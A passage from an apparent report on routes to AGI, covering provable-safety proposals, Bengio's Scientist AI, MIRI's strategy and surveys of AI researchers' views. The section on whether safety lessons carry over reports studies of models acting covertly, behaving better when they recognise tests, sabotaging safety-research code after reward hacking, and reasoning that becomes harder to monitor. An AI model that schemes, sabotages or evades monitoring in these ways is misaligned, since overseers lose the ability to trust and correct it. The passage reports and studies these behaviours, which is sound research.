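- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the AI, or a particular output, against the other two. It produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it won't.

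For example, the specification for a delivery vehicle might be that it must never hit someone standing 10 metres ahead. According to the world model, the vehicle reacts in half a second and its brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. At speed v it then needs at most 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop, so the verifier can prove that any speed up to 7.8 metres per second, or 28 kilometres an hour, is safe. As long as something enforces that limit, the proof holds even if nobody understands the neural network that drives the vehicle.

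If the road is icy and the brakes slow the vehicle by only 3 metres per second each second, the vehicle needs 14 metres to stop. It still hits the person even though the proof contains no error, because this kind of guarantee is only as reliable as the world model behind it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. A model of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one that researchers have formally derived from the laws of physics is at level 4. Engineers can write good models by hand for aircraft controls, but not for an economy or an ecosystem, so the group suggests having AI write models that people can read. For human behaviour, they suggest proving safety for a range of things people might do rather than predicting what they will do. In the example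 above, the pedestrian might step in any direction. A wider range makes the proof safer, but if the range is too wide, the vehicle may never be allowed to move.

People can write a specification for a robot that mustn't collide with anything, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to define. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could require that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. The top level on the group's scale for specifications is a complete account of everything people might want in every situation, which nobody knows how to write.

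Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that the verifier has proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, so a proof about a long task needs an extremely reliable model.

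They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI could succeed by reacting to events as they happened, or by using knowledge that no person could read and no verifier could use. Their last reply is stronger. They point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model those assumptions are at least written down where people can check them.

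The group also compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. After engineers developed a deeper theory, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory, but it also supports trial and error, because engineers had many collapsed bridges to learn from.

### A programme that changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The agency planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs first.

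ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says Dalrymple cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. Each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that it moved £18 million from developing specialised AI to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof that it works.

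Proofs suit this division of labour because they are hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI can search for a proof, and a small, trusted program can confirm that every step follows. A model can sometimes pass software tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case. Ammann expects people to shift their attention to the specifications and assumptions, since even a correct proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement.

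The incremental path therefore produced AI that is good at mathematics and code, which the proof-based programme needed. But proving that a firewall works falls far short of proving that a superintelligence is safe.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio has since proposed a design that combines the two approaches. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One part, a world model, would generate theories to explain the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

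The theoretical part is Bayesian reasoning, in which the system keeps many theories at once and gives each a probability based on how well it explains the data. This matters most when the system has to judge whether an action is dangerous. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and they put the chance that an action causes serious harm at 0.1%, 1% and 50%. The overall chance is:

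0.7 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.053

If the risk limit were 1%, a system that used only its preferred theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the action. A system that used all three theories would estimate it at 5.3% and could block the action. Bengio suggests using a Scientist AI this way as a guardrail around other companies' agents.

In practice, a neural network would estimate the probabilities, because nobody can calculate them exactly for every possible theory. Dalrymple and colleagues expect these estimates to approach the right answer as the network gets larger and is trained more. This is a mathematical result about the long run, though, and researchers will need experiments to find out how wrong a particular network is. A Scientist AI would also need a usable definition of harm. A user could also turn it into something like an agent by repeatedly asking which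 action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer.

### Whether safety lessons carry over

The case for putting theory first is much weaker if safety methods that work on today's models keep working in new situations and on stronger models. Several recent experiments have partly tested whether they do.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to act covertly, for example by withholding important information from a user. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

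The training carried over to new situations, but some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. After training, the models mentioned more often that someone might be evaluating them. The researchers altered the models' reasoning to make them more or less aware of this, and found that greater awareness caused fewer covert actions.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a case in which safety training in one setting did not carry over to another. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), they gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. Given a chance to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers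 then applied standard safety training based on ordinary conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

They also found a simple fix. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Supporters of experiment can fairly point out that nobody derived this fix from a theory of agents, but Yudkowsky could equally point out that the first attempt failed in a setting only slightly different from the one it was designed for.

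Neither experiment tested whether a method that works on a weak model will work on a much stronger one. Joshua Engels, Tegmark and colleagues came closer in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measures how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one in four games. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point gap means the stronger side should win about ten times out of eleven. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debating game but only about 9% to 14% of the time in the other three, which included finding a hidden flaw in code. Oversight succeeded less often as the supervised systems grew stronger. Games are a crude substitute for real supervision, but the results suggest that the difficulty grows with capability and that researchers can measure how fast.

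Some evidence also comes from commercial models. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. A safety tool became less reliable as the models improved, which is the kind of change that worries MIRI. But OpenAI noticed the change, as the alignment researcher in the Bob discussion would expect.

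Together, the results are evidence against the claim that lessons don't transfer at all, a claim Yudkowsky says he doesn't make. They also give developers little reason to assume, without new tests, that a method will transfer. None of the experiments involved a system that could have escaped human control, and no safe experiment could involve one.

### What theory has produced

Theory-led programmes have given AI developers few tools. AIXI can't be computed, logical induction is too slow, and the strongest guarantees cover narrow systems such as aircraft controls and secure software. Supporters of putting theory first see this as a reason to wait, since a lack of theory doesn't make an experiment safe. But if useful theory depends on having real systems to study, waiting may not produce it. Goertzel argued in 2010 that theory and experiment should develop together, and the bridges and Safeguarded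 AI both fit that view.

Other critics reject MIRI's confidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares spend their book on things other than evidence for the claim in its title. They wrote the essay to defend their own work on AI against people who say it will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the question. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is harder to attribute to self-interest. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that one is more than 98% likely. Few people would call even a 10% chance of takeover acceptable, but at that level, experiments that reduced the risk further would look more worthwhile than they do to someone who considers failure almost certain.

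### MIRI's own verdict

MIRI has changed its research direction several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, then moved in 2017 to new research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the work begun in 2017 had "largely failed", a remark people sometimes misread as a verdict on agent foundations.

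On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in it Yudkowsky said in earnest terms that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment.

In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that researchers, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and put policy and public communication ahead of research. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The institute still supports some alignment research, but its main aim is an international halt until people understand AI systems far better.

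Some people around MIRI disagreed. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, thought research was its greater strength and wanted more of it to be empirical. A reader of the strategy update argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, too few to show it was hopeless. The reader compared them to physicists before Einstein, who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time.

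Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt to align a superintelligence at all. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps through brain emulation, and leave the problem to those smarter people.

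## What surveys have found about researchers' views

MIRI and the large laboratories argue publicly about how to approach AGI, but most AI researchers work for neither, and surveys are the main evidence of what these researchers think. In the best-known surveys, researchers answered questions about which methods would work, how fast development should go and what AI companies should do about safety. None of the questions directly addressed whether to reach AGI through a series of working systems, testing each one before designing the next, so the answers are only indirect evidence for or against Goertzel's claim that most researchers favour a step-by-step path.

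### The closest questions to a direct one

In 2023 GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, asked experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. It invited 92 people from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Three of the statements concern working in steps:

- Laboratories should deploy powerful models in stages, starting with few users and uses and adding more as they become confident that a model is safe.
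- They should increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually.
- They should not deploy models much more capable than any that already exist.

All but one of the 50 statements had majority support, so at least two of these three did. On average, about 85% of the experts agreed with each statement. Experts at AGI laboratories agreed slightly more on average than those from universities or civil society, although GovAI found no significant difference between the groups on any single statement.

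This is good evidence that experts on AI safety and governance favor gradual development. But they were choosing safeguards for companies that had already decided to build AGI. An expert could want those companies to release models in stages and also think that language models will never become AGI, or that nobody should try to build it.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society for AI researchers, ran a larger survey for a report by 24 experienced members of the field. AAAI (2025) received 475 replies, 67% from academics and 19% from corporate researchers, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* quotes the report's summary of their answers on AGI, which describes "a cautious yet forward-moving approach" and lists "gradual innovation" among researchers' priorities.

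That wording is the panel's interpretation of answers to questions about scaling, priorities, public control and a halt to AGI research. It comes very close to Goertzel's claim but doesn't confirm it, because someone could give the majority's answer to all four and have no opinion on whether to build AGI in steps.

### Which methods researchers expect to work

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first large surveys on the route to human-level AI. They received 170 replies from four groups: people who had attended a conference on the theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI society, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose any number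 from a list.

| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that are completely unknown today | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
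| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

No approach won a majority in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Today's language models combine neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, and each of these attracted fewer than 40% of respondents. The survey began within months of AlexNet's success in 2012, before most of the field had moved to large neural networks. A funder who relied on these answers would have given neural networks no special priority. The respondents may still turn out to be right, because nobody yet knows what the first human-level machine will need.

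The overall figures also hide a large disagreement about brain emulation. Forty-six percent of attendees of the AGI conferences chose it, while none of the most-cited authors did. The groups otherwise gave similar answers.

More than a decade later, AAAI asked the narrower question of whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% of those who answered thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports this result. The panel's researchers pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events. LeCun and Hassabis describe much the same weaknesses.

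The 76% probably comes from fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those for the AAAI report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that learn by acting in an environment.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. All of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, says that Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. It then asked whether current methods could produce one:

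- 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.
- 26.2% said that current methods might be enough.
- 19.4% said that current methods are enough.

Expectations were lower for superintelligence, which Cybernews defined as a system far better than the best human experts in many fields. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough.

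AAAI's 76% and Cybernews's 52.4% come from questions too different to show whether researchers have become more confident in current methods. Some may have, since models improved a great deal between the two surveys. But a researcher could also give both answers without changing her mind. Suppose she expects AGI to come from dozens of modest improvements to memory, training and the software around a model, with no single discovery standing out. She could tell AAAI that scaling alone is unlikely to work and tell Cybernews that AGI doesn't need a fundamental breakthrough. She would then be counted as a sceptic in the AAAI survey and as having some confidence in current methods in the Cybernews one.

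Her view also best fits the word "incremental", but neither survey gave her a way to express it. AAAI's 76% includes both people who expect a long series of small advances and people who think the field needs to start again with a different design. Cautious supporters of scaling and people who don't know could both have chosen Cybernews's middle answer, that current methods might be enough.

People who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't necessarily think it is far away, either. Of the 103 respondents to Cybernews's survey, 22.3% (23 people) thought AGI already existed, 24.3% (25) expected it within two years and 19.4% (20) expected it in three to five years, which makes 68 people in all. In answer to another question, 54 respondents said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since 68 and 54 add up to 19 more than the number of respondents, at least 19 people must be in both groups. Most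 of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, which Alexander thinks is possible.

Twenty-three people said AGI already exists, but only 20 said current methods are enough to build it, so at least three gave answers that seem inconsistent. They may have understood "current methods" more narrowly than Cybernews intended, or given the two questions little thought.

### Support for other designs

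AAAI also asked about some of the rival designs, and found considerable interest in combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. It asked respondents to estimate the smallest share of symbolic techniques that a system would need to reason at a human level. The answers were:

| Smallest share of symbolic techniques needed | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| At least 50%, but less than 75% | 37.0% |
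| 75% or more | 24.8% |

Marcus could reasonably find this somewhat encouraging. Of the respondents, 76.9% also considered it very important to integrate learning with reasoning. However, only about 260 people answered this group of questions, and it isn't obvious how to measure how much of a system is symbolic. For instance, respondents may have disagreed about whether to count the code that a language model writes and runs.

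About 150 people answered the questions on embodied AI, and 75% of them agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Just over half thought robotics was useful for the work, and another 20% thought it essential. Only 35% considered artificial evolution a promising route to embodied AI. AAAI acknowledges that people who chose to answer these questions probably like robotics more than their colleagues do.

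These answers show that many researchers want the field to explore more designs, but not that they want to change how it does research. Brooks and LeCun, for example, rejected the dominant designs of their day but still built and tested their own in steps.

### What researchers think of testing

The incremental path depends on good tests. In AAAI's survey, 90% of respondents spent more than a tenth of their working time evaluating AI systems, and 30% spent more than three-tenths. Yet 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was impeding AI research, while 8% disagreed.

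Asked about the biggest obstacle to evaluating AI, 40% of respondents to AAAI's survey chose a lack of suitable methods. Another 26% chose the difficulty of seeing how the systems work inside, and 18% chose cost or time, which more money would help with.

These figures are some of the best evidence that AI is experimental in practice. They also count against a complacent version of the incremental view, in which developers can rely on each test to show what to fix next. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, writes in the report's introduction that researchers now focus less on properties they designed and validated than on behaviour that emerges from AI systems. She thinks this makes "principled empirical evaluation more important than ever."

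Researchers' answers to AAAI's questions about reasoning hint at their views on proof. When asked what a process needs to count as reasoning, only 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness and 23.7% chose the use of a formal system and solver. These low figures surprised AAAI's panel, which suggested that the field should do more to explain what formal methods have achieved. But 71.7% of respondents thought it very important that people can explain and verify an AI's reasoning. These findings are compatible, because researchers can want to check a system's conclusions without requiring a guarantee that all of them will be correct.

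Neither answer shows how many researchers favour a theory-first approach to AGI. A researcher might accept plausible but fallible reasoning in a search engine and still demand a proof of safety for a system that could take over the world.

### Aims and a possible halt

AAAI also asked what researchers should aim for, and 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, which 23% preferred. These options don't match the two sides of the dispute about how to reach AGI. OpenAI says it is pursuing AGI and also that it weighs the risks and benefits of each release, so its employees could defend either answer. A critic of AGI who wants only useful, specialised tools would choose the risk-benefit option without endorsing any path to AGI.

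The question about a halt is more informative because it comes close to describing the theory-first position. AAAI asked whether researchers should halt work on AGI until they can fully control such systems, and The Decoder reports that 70% were opposed. Most respondents seem to think that work on capabilities and safety should go ahead together, a view Goertzel held in 2010.

RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority a little differently, as people who either don't support a halt or think nobody could enforce one. Someone in the second group might support a halt if every country agreed to it, so the 70% is an upper limit on the share who think continuing is better in principle.

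In the same survey, 82% thought the public should control AGI systems that private companies develop, so respondents who want research to continue don't necessarily trust companies with the result. Staged release lets the developer decide each step, and someone could support it as an engineering method but still object to the developer being in charge.

AI Impacts, the group that studied sudden jumps in technology, has also run several surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It received 2,778 replies in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. In the 2023 survey, 70% said AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

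AI Impacts also asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop might make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Roughly half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that this argument was broadly right. This suggests that they see a serious possibility that AI will eventually improve too quickly for people to test and correct one system before the next arrives. Someone with this worry could still favour the incremental path for now, but would need a plan for when progress speeds up.

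### How fast to go

In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In October 2026, Cybernews asked what should happen to the pace of development of the most advanced models.

| Preferred pace | AI Impacts, 2023 | Cybernews, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Not offered | 15.7% |
| Slower | 34.7% | 39.2% |
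| Current pace | 26.9% | 25.5% |
| Faster | 38.4% | Not separately reported |
| Other answers | None | 19.6% |

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were almost evenly divided on the pace of AI progress, though slightly more wanted it faster than slower. Few wanted a drastic change, with 4.8% choosing "much slower" and 15.6% choosing "much faster".

By contrast, the Cybernews figures for slowing and pausing add up to 54.9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes this as more than half favouring "slowing or stopping" frontier AI development. "Stopping" is a little strong, since Playtech describes the pause as a temporary suspension.

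Researchers may well have become more cautious between the two surveys. Cybernews ran its survey less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and weeks after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. But progress was faster in 2026, so "current pace" referred to a different speed in each survey. A researcher who wanted the 2023 speed both times could have answered "current pace" in 2023 and "slower" in 2026.

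People who want to slow down worry about different risks. When Cybernews asked about the greatest risk from AI over the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Another 28.2% chose effects on society, including the concentration of power in a few companies, and 20.4% chose AI systems pursuing goals that their designers did not intend. Staged release helps most against misuse, provided that developers can spot it early and restrict a model before many people have access. It helps less against concentrated power because the company keeps control at every stage.

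Respondents were fairly hopeful despite their worry about the risks. Nearly half (48.5%) expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, compared with 29.1% who expected a bad one. Yet 63.7% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

The answers on pace are compatible with AAAI's finding that 70% oppose a halt. Amodei, for example, would be in the majority in both surveys, because he wants AI companies to slow down but not stop.

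The answers to these questions are therefore weak evidence of whether researchers favour working in steps. A laboratory can slow down by spending longer on each of a series of small improvements, or by waiting two years and then training one very large model. Whatever its pace, it is on an incremental path only if it tests intermediate systems and learns from them.

### Laboratories and universities

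Interviews let researchers explain how they expect progress to happen, which a fixed list of answers doesn't allow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of 182 invited researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked for leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

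The interviews were about automated AI research, so the participants were not directly describing a path to AGI. The two subjects are closely linked for someone like Amodei, who expects AI to help produce its successors. But a system could excel at training language models and still be unable to run a hospital ward.

Seventeen of the 25 described a similar gradual progression, in which AI first makes human researchers faster, then takes over parts of a project while people set the overall direction, and finally carries out whole projects on its own. One company researcher expected that a model that was very good at coding would need only a little more work to become very good at machine-learning research. METR's later finding that people still led most research at Anthropic fits the early part of this progression.

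Field and colleagues found that participants disagreed about whether there is already a clear path to the last stage. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought "incremental improvements" could get there, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require new concepts. Former company researchers had mixed views.

The divide was not absolute. A professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work expected AI to search through the many choices that affect how a model performs. With enough computing power, it could try many of them, measure the results and use them to choose what to try next. Turing proposed the same method for finding a good child machine, but with a human experimenter making the choices.

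A PhD student disagreed, doubting that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field. Nobody can reliably recognise such an idea beforehand, so researchers have no good score to train a model on. Fifteen participants similarly distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

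Other participants pointed to practical limits, with computing power coming up in 11 interviews and data in five. These limits could slow the feedback loop even if no new concepts were needed, because an AI system doing research would still need computers to test its ideas.

Participants offered several explanations for the divide between companies and universities. One former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories have repeatedly seen progress prove sceptical arguments wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crank. Some participants thought that strong believers were more likely to join the companies. Others pointed out that the companies need to impress investors.

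All of these could be true at once. Company researchers see unpublished results and may know more about what the next model can do. They also have more reason to believe their employers' methods will work. The interviews can't show which side is right, and Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about a consensus.

The divide may help explain the AAAI survey's result on scaling, since two-thirds of its respondents were academics. A similar survey of mostly company researchers might find more support for current methods. It might also find less agreement than the companies' public statements suggest, because employees would answer anonymously.

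Twenty interview participants gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would keep to themselves any models that could greatly speed up AI research. Ten expected them to, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did. Those who expected companies to keep the models often said that releasing them would help competitors. They also thought a company might gain more by using its limited computing power for its own research. Those who expected a release mostly pointed to the companies' need for revenue.

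These were predictions, and some participants who expected secrecy considered it dangerous. If the predictions are right, laboratories could keep improving their systems in steps but stop releasing them in stages. One PhD student suggested that a company might train a very capable model, use it internally, and sell only a smaller, cheaper model that had learned from it.

Twenty of the 25 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Participants were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI crossed them. An exact limit, such as a score on a particular test, may not reflect the danger people care about, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Almost all the participants favoured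 more openness about what companies are doing, which would at least let outsiders see each step.

By October 2026, 26.2% of the researchers in Cybernews's survey thought AI could already improve itself recursively with little human involvement. Another 21.4% expected this within two years. Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet improve itself recursively, though its stricter definition allows no human help.

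### The results and the three senses of "incremental"

A survey result can be about building AI systems in steps, releasing them in steps, or learning in steps how to make them safe. Several of the most often quoted results are mainly about something else, such as which design to use.

| Result | Sense of "incremental" | How it bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI: 50 statements on good practice | Building and releasing | Directly, but as advice to companies already trying to build AGI |
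| AAAI: "gradual innovation" | Building | Weakly, because this is the panel's summary of other answers |
| Müller and Bostrom: no approach chosen by a majority | Building | Weakly, because any of the approaches could proceed in steps |
| AAAI: 76% doubt that scaling will yield AGI | Building | Weakly, because it includes people who expect many small advances |
| Cybernews: 52.4% expect AGI to need a breakthrough | Building | Weakly, because researchers can look for a breakthrough by experiment |
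| AAAI: 75% see a lack of rigour in evaluation | Building and safety | Indirectly, as a warning about the tests that both depend on |
| AAAI: 77% put acceptable risk and benefit first | Safety | Weakly, because it concerns the aim more than the method |
| AAAI: 70% oppose a halt until full control is possible | Safety | Fairly directly, though some may oppose a halt only as unenforceable |
| AI Impacts and Cybernews: preferred pace | None directly | A slower or faster developer could work in steps or in jumps |
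| Field and colleagues: company researchers expect incremental improvements | Building | Directly, but for automated AI research |
| Field and colleagues: half of those with a clear view expect internal use | Releasing | As a prediction that staged release may break down |

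## How far the surveys can be trusted

The result of an expert survey can depend on who counts as an expert, who is invited, who replies, how the questions are worded and how the answers are combined. Any of these could have skewed the AAAI and Cybernews figures on whether current methods will produce AGI.

### Who counts as an expert

GovAI chose which 92 people to invite, whereas AI Impacts follows a rule. For its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. This rule makes it harder for organisers to favour people who agree with them. But it gives a PhD student with one paper on timetabling the same weight as the person in charge of training a large language model, and it leaves out company engineers who build leading models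 but no longer publish.

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers' answers about how research works deserve more trust than their answers about when AGI will arrive. Those who run experiments every week know from experience whether small tests help them decide what to build next, but they have no such experience of AGI arriving.

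### Chance and silence

Suppose an organiser picks experts at random from a very large group and all of them reply. The result can still be off by chance, and the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error for a random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people who replied. In about 95% of random samples, the result falls within this margin of the true figure. For AAAI's 76% of 475 people, the margin is about 4 points. If only about 170 of them answered the question on scaling, it is about 6 points. For Cybernews's 52.4% of 103 people, it is about 10 points, so the share of all researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough could easily be 45% or 60%.

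Suppose that only 15% of the people invited reply, as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and that 76% of respondents agree with some statement. Then only 0.15 × 0.76, or about 11%, of everyone invited are known to agree. The share of all invitees who agree depends mostly on the views of the 85% who didn't reply.

| Share of non-respondents who agree | Share of everyone invited who agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
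| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 76% | 76% |
| 100% | 96% |

The top and bottom rows are far-fetched. The majority would disappear only if fewer than about 45% of non-respondents agreed, 31 points below the figure for respondents. A gap that large would be unusual, but the answers alone can't rule it out.

Non-response is the worse problem because a bigger survey doesn't fix it. If an organiser invited 200,000 people and 30,000 replied, the margin of error from chance would shrink to half a point, but the true figure could still be anywhere from 11% to 96%, depending on how the other 170,000 would have answered. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine's mailing list contained too many better-off voters, and Landon's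 supporters were also more likely to reply.

### How AI Impacts checked for missing opinions

AI Impacts found working email addresses for 18,459 researchers in 2023, and 2,778 of them took part. To try to attract people whatever their opinions, it described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. In a pilot, researchers offered $50 were much more likely to reply than those offered nothing, so AI Impacts offered everyone the payment. It also sent at least four reminders. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it.

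The organisers looked up public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and industry researchers were 61% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also less likely than average to reply.

The shortage of industry researchers matters most for the dispute about routes, because Field and colleagues found that people at leading AI companies had more faith in incremental improvements than academics did. But it might not distort the results much. Suppose 30% of non-respondents work in industry, which would mean that about 18% of respondents do. Suppose also that half of industry researchers think current methods will be enough for AGI, compared with a fifth of everyone else. Then 25% of respondents would hold that view, compared with 28% of everyone invited.

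A comparison like this can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar jobs and backgrounds. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, describes another check in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Critics suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to take part, which would inflate the survey's estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, Grace found a median estimate of 5%, the same as for the whole group.

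This answers that particular criticism well, but it doesn't show whether people's views on scaling affected how likely they were to reply. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, but only 12 people used it. Two of them mentioned, among other reasons, that they disliked what such research might be used for.

Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests offering some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers. If they don't, there is less reason to worry about those who still refuse. Her *FAQ* defends her own work, but AI Impacts has published more about its non-respondents than most survey organisers do. She compares AI Impacts' 15% response rate with the 4% rate of a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues.

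### One question, two dates

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level for every task by 2047 and for every occupation by 2116.

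An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart. The gap is unlikely to come from differences of opinion between the two groups of respondents, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and more than 700 people answered each one.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of such a job may well choose a later date for all jobs.

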